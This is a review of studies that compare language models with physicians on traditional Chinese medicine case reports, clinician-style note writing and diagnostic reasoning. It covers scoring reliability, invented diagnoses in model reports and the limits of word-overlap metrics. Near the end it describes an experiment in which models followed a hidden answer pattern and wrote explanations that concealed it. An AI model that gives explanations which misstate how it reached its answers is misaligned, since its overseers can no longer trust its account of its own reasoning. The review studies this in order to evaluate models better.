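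The twelve general-purpose models and four TCM-specialised ones (BianCang, HuatuoGPT-2, Huatuo and BenCao) were all available by 1 September 2025. Each model wrote a report on every case. Each physician reported on six cases, with some choice of specialty, and six physicians reported on each case. This produced 22 reports per case and 1,320 in all.

Physicians and models worked from the same written record and followed the same example of the required format. Each report had nine fields: TCM diagnosis, syndrome, conventional diagnosis, treatment principle, prescription name, ingredients, doses, usage (how to prepare and take the medicine) and medical advice. Five senior TCM physicians scored every field from 1 to 5 without knowing which physician or model had written the report.

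BenCao is a version of GPT-4o that Xie, Yu and colleagues (*BenCao*, 2025) adapted to TCM through what they call instruction tuning. Five of the comparison's twelve authors also worked on BenCao, although the declaration of competing interests mentions only one of the five. BenCao finished behind the strongest general-purpose models, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism.

### The scores

On average across the nine fields, DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.667 points higher than the physicians, Claude Opus 4 scored 0.629 higher, and GPT-5 scored 0.627 higher. The team also ranked the 16 models and the physicians' average on each case.

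| Entrant | Cases won against the physicians' average | Average rank out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 58 of 60 | 4.34 |
| GPT-5 | 55 of 60 | 4.83 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 57 of 60 | 4.92 |
| o3 | 55 of 60 | 4.96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57 of 60 | 5.28 |
| Physicians' average | – | 13.18 |

The team's statistical test could separate two entrants only if they differed by about 3.2 ranks or more, so the order of the top five is unreliable. The physicians trail all five by a much wider margin.

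The models' lead over the physicians was largest on medical advice and usage, where several models scored more than a point higher. These two fields do not account for the whole lead. DeepSeek-R1 led by an average of 0.667 points per field, or 6 points over nine fields. If it led by a little over a point on each of these two, it would still lead by an average of about half a point on the other seven.

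Xie and colleagues also report that the models' advantage tended to be larger on harder cases. Some of this is probably a statistical artefact. When six physicians happen to do badly on a case, their low average makes the case look hard and also widens the models' lead.

These results come from models that their developers have since replaced. DeepSeek (2026) lists V4-Pro among its August 2026 releases and V4.1-Flash among its September releases.

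### Longer prescriptions, familiar herbs

The models' prescriptions scored well but were not much like the physicians'. Most of the leading general-purpose models prescribed more herbs than the physicians did for the same case, at higher total doses. GPT-5, o3 and Claude Opus 4 differed most from the physicians, while GPT-4o, Llama 4 Maverick and BenCao were fairly close. HuatuoGPT-2, by contrast, prescribed few herbs at very low total doses.

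The models prescribed licorice more often than the physicians did, by 26 percentage points. They also prescribed codonopsis more often, by 22 points, and poria, by about 18. All three are ingredients of a standard formula for strengthening the spleen. A model that adds them by default will seldom write something a TCM doctor would call wrong, but the choice may be based little on the particular patient. The physicians used aconite, dried ginger, prepared rehmannia and chicken gizzard lining slightly more often than the models did.

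Doses differed even where both groups chose the same herb. In 37 cases where both prescribed bupleurum, the models gave an average of 7.56 g more than the physicians. Mrs Wu's second prescription contains 12 g of it, so the same difference would bring her dose to nearly 20 g. For five other herbs, including salvia and rehmannia, the models gave between 2.75 and 4.27 g less. The models' higher totals therefore probably come mainly from longer lists of herbs.

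Some of the models' choices would also be impractical. Xie and colleagues found that the models prescribed expensive herbs such as ginseng and dendrobium, as well as pangolin scales and antelope horn, which come from protected or endangered animals. In the researchers' view, the physicians wrote shorter and cheaper prescriptions and more often planned to adjust them at a follow-up visit, while the models tended to reach fixed conclusions. The models also combined separate judgements about each symptom, whereas a physician would look for one syndrome that explained them all.

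The team measured how similar the answers were within each group and between the two. The models' answers were more alike than the physicians' on syndromes, ingredients and prescriptions, but less alike on TCM diagnosis, conventional diagnosis and usage. This is consistent with models drawing on shared TCM knowledge while physicians prescribe from their own habits, though similar wording could also make the models' answers look alike.

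### Invented details and repeated templates

The general-purpose models sometimes kept to the main problem but added conditions the physicians did not mention. In a kidney case, the physicians noted chronic nephritis, blood in the urine, poor kidney function and high blood pressure. GPT-5 added atrial fibrillation, high uric acid, a stage of chronic kidney disease and a history of anticoagulant treatment. Gemini 2.5 Pro added insomnia to a case of cough and throat obstruction, then included fried ziziphus seed in the prescription to calm the patient. Doubao-1.6-Thinking added an enlarged left ventricle, a calcified aortic valve and chronic gastritis to a case of palpitations.

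Xie and colleagues call these additions hallucinations, but they present them by comparison with what the physicians wrote. A comparison with the case record would be more convincing, because a model could properly work out the stage of a kidney disease from a laboratory result that no physician mentioned, but could not work out that someone had taken anticoagulants. The paper gives examples rather than rates, so readers cannot tell how often each model did this.

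An average over nine fields can also hide a serious error. A report whose dose score drops from 5 to 1 loses only 0.44 points overall, less than DeepSeek-R1's average lead over the physicians.

The three weak TCM-specialised models failed more crudely, by giving different patients the same answer. BianCang diagnosed *feiwei*, a wasting disease of the lungs in TCM, in 42 of its 60 responses and prescribed Feiwei decoction in 27. It gave this diagnosis to a patient with kidney disease and another with metastatic breast cancer. HuatuoGPT-2 prescribed Tianma Gouteng decoction 32 times, and diagnosed acute hepatitis with jaundice in a woman who had polycystic ovary syndrome. Huatuo repeated one diagnosis and much the same prescription for patients with kidney, thyroid, throat and menstrual complaints.

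This is hard to reconcile with the claim by BianCang's developers that their experiments showed the model's "effectiveness and superiority". Performance on a developer's own tests may not carry over to long outpatient records, or something may have gone wrong when the evaluation team ran the models. A weak model may copy from an example in its instructions, but BianCang and HuatuoGPT-2 repeated different answers, so copying from the format example they shared cannot explain both.

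These failures do not show that specialised training is useless. Huatuo dates from 2023 and builds on an early LLaMA model, so comparing it with GPT-5 mixes the effect of TCM training with those of age and size. Comparing BenCao with GPT-4o is fairer because BenCao derives from GPT-4o. BenCao had the better average rank, but it beat the physicians in 46 cases and GPT-4o did so in 50, so specialisation helped little, if at all.

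### Could the raters recognise the models?

All the reports followed the same format, but the models filled it in differently. Xie and colleagues noted these habits:

| Model | Habits of writing |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT models | Explanations in brackets, classical formula names, cautious conventional diagnoses, advice in long paragraphs |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasons in brackets, warnings that treatment was "for reference only", occasional English reasoning left in a Chinese report |
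| Qwen3-256B | Explanations in brackets, its own names for "modified" formulas, sometimes very long advice |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Dense explanation, technical terms, detailed instructions for processing herbs, several tentative diagnoses |
| Claude Opus 4 | Practical notes on preparing ingredients and on how urgently to dispense them |

The physicians wrote more concisely than the models and mostly gave results without explanations. A rater who had read a few dozen reports could probably tell which came from a model, even without knowing which model. Raters who recognized a model's report might have scored more strictly or more generously, and the study did not check how often they guessed correctly.

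### What the agreement figures mean

Xie and colleagues report the ICC for the average of all five raters and conclude that the scoring was highly reliable. Rearranging the averaging formula from the previous section gives an estimate of a single rater's reliability, R / (5 − 4R), where R is the reliability of the five-rater average. The estimate is 0.668 / (5 − 2.672), or 0.29, for the physicians' prescriptions and 0.903 / (5 − 3.612), or 0.65, for the models' prescriptions.

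| Field | Physicians' reports, five raters | Physicians' reports, one rater | Models' reports, five raters | Models' reports, one rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional diagnosis | 0.824 | 0.48 | 0.957 | 0.82 |
| TCM diagnosis | 0.847 | 0.53 | 0.945 | 0.77 |
| Syndrome | 0.785 | 0.42 | 0.913 | 0.68 |
| Treatment principle | 0.712 | 0.33 | 0.922 | 0.70 |
| Prescription | 0.668 | 0.29 | 0.903 | 0.65 |
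| Ingredients | 0.667 | 0.29 | 0.908 | 0.66 |
| Doses | 0.897 | 0.64 | 0.901 | 0.65 |
| Usage | 0.643 | 0.26 | 0.645 | 0.27 |
| Medical advice | 0.766 | 0.40 | 0.926 | 0.71 |

One senior physician's score for another physician's prescription thus contains more error than signal.

The ICC may be higher for the models' reports because they varied more in quality, which raises the ICC even if raters find the reports no easier to judge. Bobak, Barr and O'Malley (2018), in *Estimation of an inter-rater intra-class correlation coefficient that overcomes common assumption violations*, analysed the scores two raters gave to 311 recorded consultations from three studies. The raters' ICC on the same scale was 0.821 in one study and 0.295 in another.

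The 60 trained physicians probably wrote prescriptions of broadly similar quality, whereas the 16 models included both GPT-5 and one that prescribed a lung remedy for breast cancer. A rough calculation shows how far below the others the three weak models would have to score to explain the difference between the groups. It assumes that the raters' errors are equally large for both groups and that the other 13 models vary only as much as the physicians do. The ratio of real variance to error variance, r / (1 − r), is about 0.40 for the physicians' prescriptions and 1.86 for the models'. If the three weak models score *d* points lower than the rest, they add (3/16) × (13/16) × *d*² to the variance. To produce the whole difference between the two ratios, *d* would have to be about 3.1 times a single rater's typical error.

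If that error is 0.6 points, the weak models would have to score 1.9 points below the others, which seems quite possible given their answers. If it is 0.8, the gap would have to be 2.5 points, which is a lot on a scale from 1 to 5. The weak models could therefore explain most or perhaps all of the difference. Recalculating the ICC without them would show how much they explain.

The usage scores support this explanation. Usage was the field where the weak models showed some strengths, and its ICC is practically the same for models (0.645) and physicians (0.643), but 0.748 for all the reports together. The pooled ICC is higher because several models scored more than a point above the physicians on usage, and pooling counts this difference between the groups as real variation, even though the raters were no more consistent.

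### How well the models' lead holds up

Each model's score on a case was compared with the average score of six physicians, which one very poor report could drag down. The leading models also did well against individual physicians. DeepSeek-R1 outscored an average of 5.7 of the six physicians on each case. Only about 18 of the 360 physician reports equalled or beat the model's, so the use of an average cannot explain its lead.

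The choice of physicians is a more serious concern. Eleven were paediatricians, although the youngest patient was 26. Ten practised *tuina*, a form of therapeutic massage, and eight practised acupuncture, but the selection contained no musculoskeletal cases. These 29 physicians make up almost half the group, and many of them probably wrote herbal prescriptions for patients they would not normally treat. Letting them choose cases near their specialty would have helped only if the selection included such cases. On the other hand, the team had recruited 67 physicians and dropped seven after checking for incomplete or badly formatted reports. Dropping them may have raised the physicians' average a little. Separate scores for the 22 general TCM practitioners would make a better baseline.

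Everyone also started from a complete record. For Mrs Wu, somebody would already have noticed the greasy coating on her tongue, felt her tight pulse and asked about the hot-water bottle. *Hx2Dx* (Ravenda, Cesarini and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a complete record helps models in conventional medicine. The study turned 1,000 published cases into simulated consultations. The model began with a one-sentence referral, questioned a simulated patient who volunteered nothing, and could request the results of tests the original doctors had done. It had to name a diagnosis within 50 turns. Every model was less accurate in these consultations than when it received the whole case at once, largely because it failed to ask the right questions.

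Zhou and colleagues recommend similar step-by-step consultations for evaluating TCM models. It is hard to predict how these consultations would change Xie's result, because the physicians also had to work from paper and could not ask questions or feel a pulse.

The required format probably gave the models a clearer advantage. Dr Shen may tell Mrs Wu to avoid cold food without writing it down, but a rater can only score what is on the page. Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared DeepSeek-R1 with their ten practitioners on five published cases in March 2025. The model scored 33.80 in total and the practitioners 28.97. Their scores for diagnosing the disease were almost the same, at 4.40 and 4.41, but the model scored 4.00 on precautions and the practitioners 2.39, a gap that made up a third of the model's total lead.

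Presentation may also influence raters who mean to judge medical content. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) analysed 26,804 blinded comparisons in which more than 736 clinicians judged answers from 13 models. Length, clarity and completeness together predicted the clinicians' preferences slightly better than their own ratings of accuracy and harmlessness did. The most preferred model, GPT-OSS-120B, failed on harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings, compared with 5.0% for DeepSeek-Chat, which came third. The models did not all answer the same questions, so these figures cannot be used to rank them by safety.

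Xie's raters scored each field separately, which should limit the influence of presentation. Length alone does not explain the ranking of the leading models, since GPT-5 produced by far the longest output and Claude Opus 4 was relatively concise, yet they scored almost the same. Presentation could still have widened the gap between models and physicians, particularly on usage and advice.

The raters scored each report with the patient's original diagnosis and prescription at hand, so their scores reflect both the report's quality and its agreement with one doctor. A reasonable alternative might lose points. A long prescription might gain points because it is more likely to include the herbs on record. Lingdan-V2's herb overlap rose in a similar way when it learned to list more herbs. Unlike the MYCIN team, Xie and colleagues did not have the raters judge the original treatment, so it is unknown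 how the treating doctors would have scored.

The paper is also inconsistent about how many doctors treated these patients. One table gives 42 contributing physicians for the 60 cases, while the methods section gives 12. The reference answers would reflect a fairly wide range of habits if 42 doctors contributed, but if only 12 did, each would have supplied five cases on average and the scores would partly measure agreement with a small group.

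Even so, the scoring alone is unlikely to explain such a large lead over so many reports. DeepSeek-R1 and the models that scored closest to it probably did write reports that senior TCM physicians consider better than those of this group of physicians, when both work from a finished record. The prescriptions show that a report rated better is not necessarily closer to what physicians do.

### Seven junior physicians with DeepSeek's help

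Xie and colleagues also tested whether a model could improve physicians' reports. Seven junior physicians first worked on the cases alone, then revised their reports after seeing DeepSeek's suggestions. The five senior raters scored both versions without knowing which was which, and the revised reports scored 0.836 points higher on average.

The individual gains were similar, with a standard deviation of 0.219 points. The reported P value of 0.016 means that all seven improved, since it is the smallest value this two-sided test can give with seven pairs (2 / 2⁷, or 0.0156).

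A before-and-after comparison on the same cases cannot show how much of the gain came from DeepSeek, because the physicians also had a second chance to think about each patient and more practice with the format. A control group that revised its reports without help would have shown how much these two factors contributed, though they seem unlikely to account for the whole 0.836-point gain.

Copying is a more likely explanation. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.667 points above the average physician. If the junior physicians started 0.17 points below that average and the two figures are on the same scale, adopting the model's reports unchanged would have produced almost exactly the observed gain. Liu's practitioners reviewed plans drafted by DeepSeek-R1 and changed most of the medication recommendations, but they scored 33.62, practically the same as the model's 33.80 on its own.

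The test therefore cannot show whether the junior physicians learned anything they could use on the next patient without help. It also cannot show whether they would have noticed an invented heart condition or an excessive dose. A stronger trial would randomly choose which cases get help, plant a few wrong suggestions among the good ones, and end with new cases that everyone handles alone.

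## Whether the text reads like a clinician's record

The sixteen models in Xie and colleagues' comparison filled in the same nine fields as the physicians, but their reports read differently. Some differences matter more than others. If a record leaves out the doses, the next doctor cannot continue the treatment, while unfamiliar phrasing hardly affects the reader. A single rating of how authentic a text seems cannot distinguish these problems, so evaluators learn more by checking each part of style fidelity separately.

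### The parts of a writing style

*Reporting Practice Matters* (Jeong, Li and colleagues, 2026) has a useful list of these parts, compiled with a radiologist's help. It covers how radiologists who see the same things on a chest X-ray write them up differently. Some use headings and others continuous prose. Some list every normal finding, while others mention only what is wrong. They also differ in how precisely they locate and measure things, which near-synonyms they choose and how they express doubt. Most of this applies to Dr Shen's notes too.

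| Part of style | How to check it | Dr Shen's notes |
|---|---|---|
| Sections and their order | List the sections in sequence | Tongue, pulse, herbs, advice |
| Length | Count words or characters | About four lines |
| Terminology | Compare the names used for the same finding | "Painful periods" where a hospital would write "adenomyosis" |
| Uncertainty | Compare the wording at the same level of confidence | "Perhaps some stasis" |
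| Omissions | Compare the note with the full examination | No mention of a normal voice or breath |
| Habitual phrasing | Find phrases that recur in her notes and are rare in her colleagues' | "Keep the belly warm, back in seven days" |

The last check requires notes from the doctor's colleagues. If every doctor in the clinic ends a note with the same words, a model that copies them has learned the clinic's style, but not necessarily her own.

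Two studies at the University of California, Irvine, examined what clinicians change in drafts by ambient scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and write a first version of the note. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (Cho, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared 71,173 draft sections with the final versions. Lay terms fell by 28.1% and clinical terms by 29.1%, so the clinicians were mainly cutting text. They replaced only about 1.2% of the deleted lay terms with a direct clinical equivalent, such as "glucose" for "sugar". Editing habits also varied widely. Of the 207 clinicians with enough notes to compare, 28 cut the drafts drastically and four changed almost nothing.

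The other study, *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), looked at expressions of uncertainty, or hedges. Clinicians who reworded a draft added hedges more often than they removed them, with 4,803 sections gaining their first hedge and 3,135 losing their last. But the reworded passages were also longer. The study's averages work out at about 2.9 hedges per 100 words before editing and 3.0 after, so most of the increase may reflect the extra text. The individual substitutions are better evidence. Clinicians changed "likely" to "possibly" or "possible" 91 times, and the reverse change was too rare to appear among the ten most common.

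An evaluator has to decide whether such a change is stylistic. Jeong's X-ray catalogue counts a change in hedging as stylistic only when the writer's confidence stays roughly the same, as when "worrisome for" becomes "concerning for". Replacing "likely" with "possibly" weakens the clinical claim.

Even experts find it hard to say which choices are personal. In *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026), three nurse practitioners judged whether each of 25 edits reflected an individual's preference or would improve the note for anyone. All three agreed on 16 edits. A tagging program based on GPT-5.5 matched the majority judgement on 13, about as many as random guessing would.

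### Case records, case reports and hospital notes

A text can be a good case report but a poor hospital note. CARE, a 2013 guideline from an international group of experts, lists thirteen items that a published case report should contain, including an abstract, a timeline, the diagnostic reasoning, the outcome, the patient's own perspective and a statement of informed consent. A hospital note is for the staff currently treating the patient. Clinicians often arrange it under four headings known as SOAP: subjective (what the patient reports), objective (what the examination and tests show), assessment and plan.

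| | TCM outpatient record | Published case report (CARE) | Hospital note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main readers | The same doctor at the next visit, and colleagues | Doctors who will never meet the patient | Staff now caring for the patient |
| Core content | Four examinations, syndrome, treatment principle, herbs and doses | Timeline, diagnostic reasoning, treatment, outcome, discussion | Complaint, findings, assessment, plan |
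| Often left out | Why the doctor chose each herb | Routine visits that add nothing to the story | Background that the team already knows |
| Usual wording | Set TCM terms, such as "pulse tight" | Full sentences, with terms explained | Fragments and abbreviations |

A general-purpose model has probably been trained on far more case reports than clinic notes, because most clinic notes are not public. If it writes up Mrs Wu's visit with an introduction and a discussion of the literature, the result follows CARE more closely but is less like anything Dr Shen would put in a file. A rater who has CARE in mind would also mark Dr Shen's real notes as incomplete. The instructions to raters therefore need to specify the type of document.

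Conventions also leave clinicians some choice within a single type of record. In the discharge summaries that *Actionable Feedback* used, some clinicians organised the hospital stay by medical problem and others by date. Some wrote bullet points and others paragraphs. The format of a model's summary can therefore annoy the doctor who has to sign it, even when the summary meets every formal requirement.

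### Teaching a model who is writing

One way to give a model a particular doctor's style is to label its training examples with their authors. Tie, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Personalized Impression Generation for PET Reports Using Large Language Models*, did this with reports on positron emission tomography (PET) scans, which show where the body takes up a radioactive tracer and are often used to look for cancer. A PET report describes the findings in 250 to 500 words and ends with an "impression", a short summary with interpretations and recommendations. The team had 37,370 reports by 65 physicians at one hospital.

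Each training example contained the type of scan, the reason for it, the findings and a code for the physician. The model learned to predict that physician's impression word by word. Because the code was the only direct clue to who wrote the impression, the model learned to associate each code with a certain length, level of detail and phrasing. When generating an impression, a user could change the code and keep the other inputs the same.

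For a patient with lung cancer, the code for one physician produced four numbered paragraphs with measurements, and the code for another produced three short sentences. The medical advice also differed. Both versions mentioned an unexplained nodule on the left adrenal gland, but the longer one recommended a dedicated CT or MRI scan, while the shorter one said that later routine scans could follow it. The first physician's real impression had described the nodule as probably benign and recommended neither. The codes had captured the physicians' habits of recommending tests, or the model's approximation of those habits, as well as their prose.

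Three nuclear medicine physicians then rated impressions by PEGASUS, the best of the twelve models the team trained, alongside the originals. Each physician reviewed twelve of their own cases and twelve of their colleagues' without being told who wrote the original. The overall score ran from 1 (unusable) to 5 (no changes needed).

| Text | Mean score |
|---|---|
| The rater's own original impression | 4.75 |
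| Model's impression of the rater's own case, in the rater's style | 4.08 |
| A colleague's original impression | 4.03 |

The model thus did about as well as a colleague. Compared with the raters' own texts, the model's lost points mainly for factual correctness and recommendations, while colleagues' texts lost them mainly for clarity, organisation and unnecessary findings. A single usefulness score made a well-phrased draft with more mistakes look equal to a sounder one in someone else's style.

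Physicians rated their own impressions 0.72 points higher than a colleague's, which roughly indicates how much familiarity can raise a score. The gap probably overstates the effect of style, because people also tend to agree with their own medical judgements, and the physicians may have recognised their own reports even without a name on them.

The ratings do not show that the code itself helped. The model always wrote in the style of the physician who had originally read the scan, so no rater scored the same case once in their own style and once in someone else's. That comparison would have required only a second run with a different code, without further training.

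### A draft first, then a style

Later projects often split the work into two steps. In *Coarse-to-Fine Personalized LLM Impressions for Streamlined Radiology Reports*, Sun, Leong and Li (2025) had the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 draft an impression, then used further instructions to adapt it. The paper describes this as matching individual radiologists' styles, but its examples are for types of reader: a basic list, a version for experts and one in plain English. The plain-English sample still contains "multiple hepatic hypodensities", meaning several dark spots on the liver.

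The complete system scored 0.420 on ROUGE, which measures overlap with the radiologist's wording, compared with 0.385 for the original Llama model. It scored lower than Llama on factual consistency, at 0.612 against 0.68. Both comparisons used only ten reports, so neither difference is reliable, but the second contradicts the paper's conclusion that consistency improved. In a larger review, radiologists judged 145 of the system's impressions to be as good as the originals, preferred the system's version in 14 cases, and preferred the original in 30.

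In *Corpus Characterization and Inverse Constitutional Fine-Tuning for Style-Aware Radiology Reports*, Li, Renner and colleagues (2026) used a language model to compare pairs of radiologists' reports and list what they had in common, such as concise sentences and a predictable order of sections. The team removed duplicates and put the resulting rules into the instructions for MedGemma-4B, a small medical model from Google, which they trained on 25,245 X-rays with their reports. Because the rules describe what radiologists share, they would move a model towards the profession's style but not towards any individual radiologist's. The team did not train a model on the same reports without the rules, so the effect of the rules is unknown.

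The corrections doctors make to drafts look like an even better source of personal style, since every signed note shows what its author wanted changed. But training on them can also teach a model to make up facts, because some corrections add information the model could not have known. *Actionable Feedback* estimates that clinicians added such information in more than 45% of 30,000 edited notes from an ambient scribe. For example, Dr Shen might hear in the corridor that Mrs Wu's sister has the same complaint and add this to the note.

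To measure the effect, Jeong and colleagues simulated clinicians' edits to summaries of hospital stays and trained three small open models on them. The models' summaries became closer to what clinicians had written but less faithful to the patients' records. Qwen-2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 3.39 to 1.94 on a five-point scale. When the team removed edits that the records did not support before training, the models kept much of the improvement and lost little accuracy. Nurse practitioners who compared summaries for ten patients broadly confirmed this. Real edits may be messier than the simulated ones.

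### Fixing the findings before choosing the words

If a model determines the findings and the wording at the same time, a change of style can alter the medical content, as it did with the adrenal nodule. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2023) therefore divided the task between two models in *Style-Aware Radiology Report Generation with RadGraph and Few-Shot Prompting*.

The first model took a chest X-ray as input and produced a list of findings and their locations, with "no" before anything absent and "maybe" before anything uncertain. The second model, GPT-3.5, received this list but not the image. It also received a few earlier lists, with the reports that a particular radiologist had written from them, and wrote a new report in that radiologist's style. Adding another radiologist's style required only a few examples and no training.

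Four radiologists wrote reports in their usual style to test how well the system could imitate them. Three physicians then each looked at 23 sets of four reports. Each set contained three reports by one radiologist and one that the system had written in that radiologist's style. The physicians identified the system's report in 14 of 69 attempts (20.3%), compared with the 25% expected from guessing. With so few attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 31%.

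The result suggests that the system's report did not stand out. It is weaker evidence that the system captured what distinguishes one radiologist's reports from another's, because the physicians never had to match a report to its supposed author. A stricter test would show them the system's imitations of two radiologists' reports and ask which was which. Each report in a set also described a different X-ray, so the physicians could not have noticed a wrong finding by comparing the texts.

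*STRIVE* (2026) applies the same division to reports on patients who have had several X-rays. A structured list determines which findings the report must contain, and the system retrieves earlier reports only as examples of style. The writing model's instructions include the line "Emulate their STYLE only; their findings are not yours." But they also restrict the words mild, moderate and severe to prominent findings, because that is how such reports usually read. Severity would normally count as medical content, so even a system built around this division has to draw a debatable line between content and style.

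The approach should suit TCM. A program could put Mrs Wu's signs, syndrome, herbs and doses in a fixed list, so that only the wording can change. Raters could then score the list and the finished note separately. The choice of herbs would have to count as medical content, even where it is one of her habits, because otherwise a change of style could change the treatment.

### What ROUGE counts

Many of these projects report ROUGE, a family of scores that compare a model's text with a reference text. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps. Its balanced form is twice the length of that series divided by the total number of words in the two texts, which makes it similar to herb overlap. BLEU, another common score, counts matching runs of consecutive words.

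Suppose Dr Shen writes "The pain eases with warmth and the pulse is tight" and a model writes "The pain worsens with warmth and the pulse is tight". Nine of the ten words match in order, so ROUGE-L is 2 × 9 / (10 + 10), or 0.90. In TCM, pain that eases with warmth suggests cold and pain that worsens with it suggests heat, so the changed word could lead to the opposite treatment. If the model had written "Tight pulse; heat relieves her pain", it would have recorded the right findings but scored 2 × 1 / (10 + 6), or about 0.13.

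In Yan's experiment, a conventional model that wrote reports directly from the X-ray had a slightly higher BLEU score than the two-step system with ten examples (0.184 against 0.180), but a lower score for naming the right findings (0.186 against 0.224). Choosing between them by BLEU would have meant picking the less accurate system. Giving GPT-3.5 ten examples instead of none raised BLEU from 0.162 to 0.180 but left the score for findings almost unchanged.

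Word overlap is also a crude measure of style. It gives an article such as "the" the same weight as a characteristic phrase, and it doesn't show whether a mismatch came from length, order or vocabulary. Li, Renner and colleagues' model rose from 0.171 to 0.484 on ROUGE-L after training, largely because the untrained version had not learned which five section headings to use. Li, Renner and colleagues rightly present this as evidence of style only, since they did not test clinical accuracy. In the PET study, ROUGE-L correlated at 0.398 with a physician's quality ratings, while two physicians' ratings correlated at 0.654 with each other. The best automatic score, from a model the team had trained on PET reports, reached 0.568.

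Scores designed for medicine can fail in a similar way. *Reporting Practice Matters* tested them by having OpenAI's o3 model rewrite radiologists' reference reports in other styles. Radiologists checked 480 of the rewritten reports and found a difference that could affect treatment in only six. On GREEN, a measure that uses a language model to look for clinical errors, one model's report scored 0.833 against the original reference but 0 against a reference that summarised the normal findings more briefly.

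Such shifts can change which model appears best. On one large set of X-rays, a model called Libra scored significantly better than CheXOne on RadCliQ, a widely used composite score. After six of the twelve kinds of rewriting, Libra scored significantly worse, and after four more the two tied. Jeong and colleagues suggest scoring models against several equivalent references and reporting how much the results vary. For Mrs Wu, this could mean one reference in the official format and another in Dr Shen's four lines.

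### When style moves the rating

Human raters do not depend on matching words, but style can still affect their judgement of the medicine. The link between length and preference in Elhassan's and Feng's studies suggests this. However, neither study varied the style while keeping the medical content fixed, so raters may have preferred longer answers because their medical content was better.

Imitating a respected style may remove some of the clues that a model wrote a text. *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (Buckley, Conci and colleagues, 2025) describes Dr CaBot, which writes case discussions like those in a long-running *New England Journal of Medicine* series. In the series, an expert receives a difficult case and explains to colleagues how to reach a diagnosis.

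CaBot is built around a general-purpose model, o3 in this test. Given a new case, it searches more than 6,000 old ones for the two most similar and shows the model how experts discussed them. By default, these come from within two years of the new case so that the style fits the period. The instructions also discourage bullet points and rule out introductions and conclusions, which the published discussions lack. For medical content, the model can search 1.6 million abstracts up to 25 times. CaBot's style comes from a genre with many authors, so it sounds like the experts in the series generally rather than any one of them.

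Five physicians compared CaBot's discussion with the published one in 31 pairs. They correctly identified the source of only 16 of the 62 texts (26%), where guessing would give 50%. One physician found "AI speech patterns" in the text by the human expert. Even if each pair counts as a single decision, with eight right out of 31, the chance of guessing that badly is below 1%. The physicians seem to have noticed a real difference between the texts but misinterpreted it, whereas Buckley and colleagues conclude that they could not tell the texts apart.

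They also gave CaBot higher scores for the quality of its diagnoses, justifications and citations, and for how well it would engage learners. CaBot may have reasoned better, or the physicians may have expected the better-written text to be human and scored it higher for that reason. The results fit either explanation because the two texts in each pair differed in both reasoning and prose. Raters can still favour a way of writing even when blinding successfully hides the author.

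An experiment could separate the effect of style from that of medical content by giving raters the same diagnosis and reasoning in different styles. The rewriting method from *Reporting Practice Matters* could produce the versions, provided that clinicians first confirmed that the medical content had not changed. Each rater would see only one version of a case, since anyone who saw both would guess the purpose. If Dr Shen's prescription for Mrs Wu scored higher in three paragraphs than in four lines, the difference would be due to presentation. A second set of texts, alike in style but with a wrong dose in some, would test whether raters notice the medical content at all.

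Not all of the effect of style should be treated as bias. Tie's paper notes that the doctors who order PET scans rely mainly on the impression to decide what to do, so a muddled one can do harm even if every statement in it is true. Li and Renner's paper cites poor communication of results as one of the three most common grounds for malpractice suits against radiologists. Jeong's X-ray study adds that following a hospital's own conventions may be part of a report's quality, which makes sense because readers then know where to find what they need.

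Standard headings and clear doses help anyone who opens Mrs Wu's file. Dr Shen's favourite phrases mainly help Dr Shen herself, because she can sign a familiar draft with fewer changes. Tie's scale, on which physicians rated how much they would have to alter, measured this second benefit. Her preferences sometimes conflict with other readers' needs. She always leaves out voice and breath when they are normal, so a draft that does the same will suit her, but a colleague who sees Mrs Wu the following month cannot tell whether anyone checked them.

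## Scoring diagnostic reasoning against clinicians

A doctor checking a model's work on a patient's case can ask whether the diagnosis is right, whether the written reasons support it, and whether the model would change its diagnosis if the next examination had an unexpected result. Many evaluations group all three under "clinical reasoning", a term that existing benchmarks often fail to define clearly, according to Garg, LeSaint and colleagues (2025). A model can do well on one of these questions and badly on another, so each needs its own score.

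| What is scored | Example from Mrs Wu's case | Usual method |
|---|---|---|
| Final diagnosis | Cold coagulation | Comparison with a reference answer |
| Written reasoning | "Warmth eases the pain and the pulse is tight, so cold is blocking the channels" | Raters or a model judge with a rubric |
| Updating | A month later her pain is distending and her pulse wiry, so cold becomes less likely | Comparison with how experts change their judgement |

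### Right answers and written reasons

Even scores for a final diagnosis can vary widely depending on what counts as correct. In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, worked on 143 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Its first diagnosis was correct in 52% of them, and its list of diagnoses included the correct one in 78.3%. Counting near misses raises that second figure to 97.9%, according to the medical reference service epocrates.

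A correct diagnosis can also rest on poor reasoning. A model might correctly diagnose Mrs Wu with cold coagulation only because textbooks often mention it alongside painful periods, without using her tongue or pulse findings. The same reasoning would misdiagnose a patient whose period pain comes from stagnant qi.

The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds* describes an experiment with 100 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a standard test of medical knowledge. The researchers replaced each correct answer with "None of the other answers", and a clinician confirmed that this was the only right choice in 68 of the questions. Models did worse on the altered questions, as we would expect if they were picking familiar options instead of working out the answer. But the drop could also have occurred because rejecting every other option is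 a harder task and "none of the others" is rarely the right answer in an exam.

Many models write out their reasoning step by step before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. This text may not show how the model reached its answer, because a model can write a convincing explanation for an answer it chose for another reason. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) cites an experiment on this problem, *Language models don't always say what they think*. The researchers gave models example questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then became more likely to choose A on new questions, and explained their choices without mentioning the pattern.

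If the instructions for Mrs Wu's case mentioned that Dr Shen suspects cold, the model might follow that hint but cite the pulse as its reason. An evaluator could remove the hint or change the pulse and see which alters the diagnosis.

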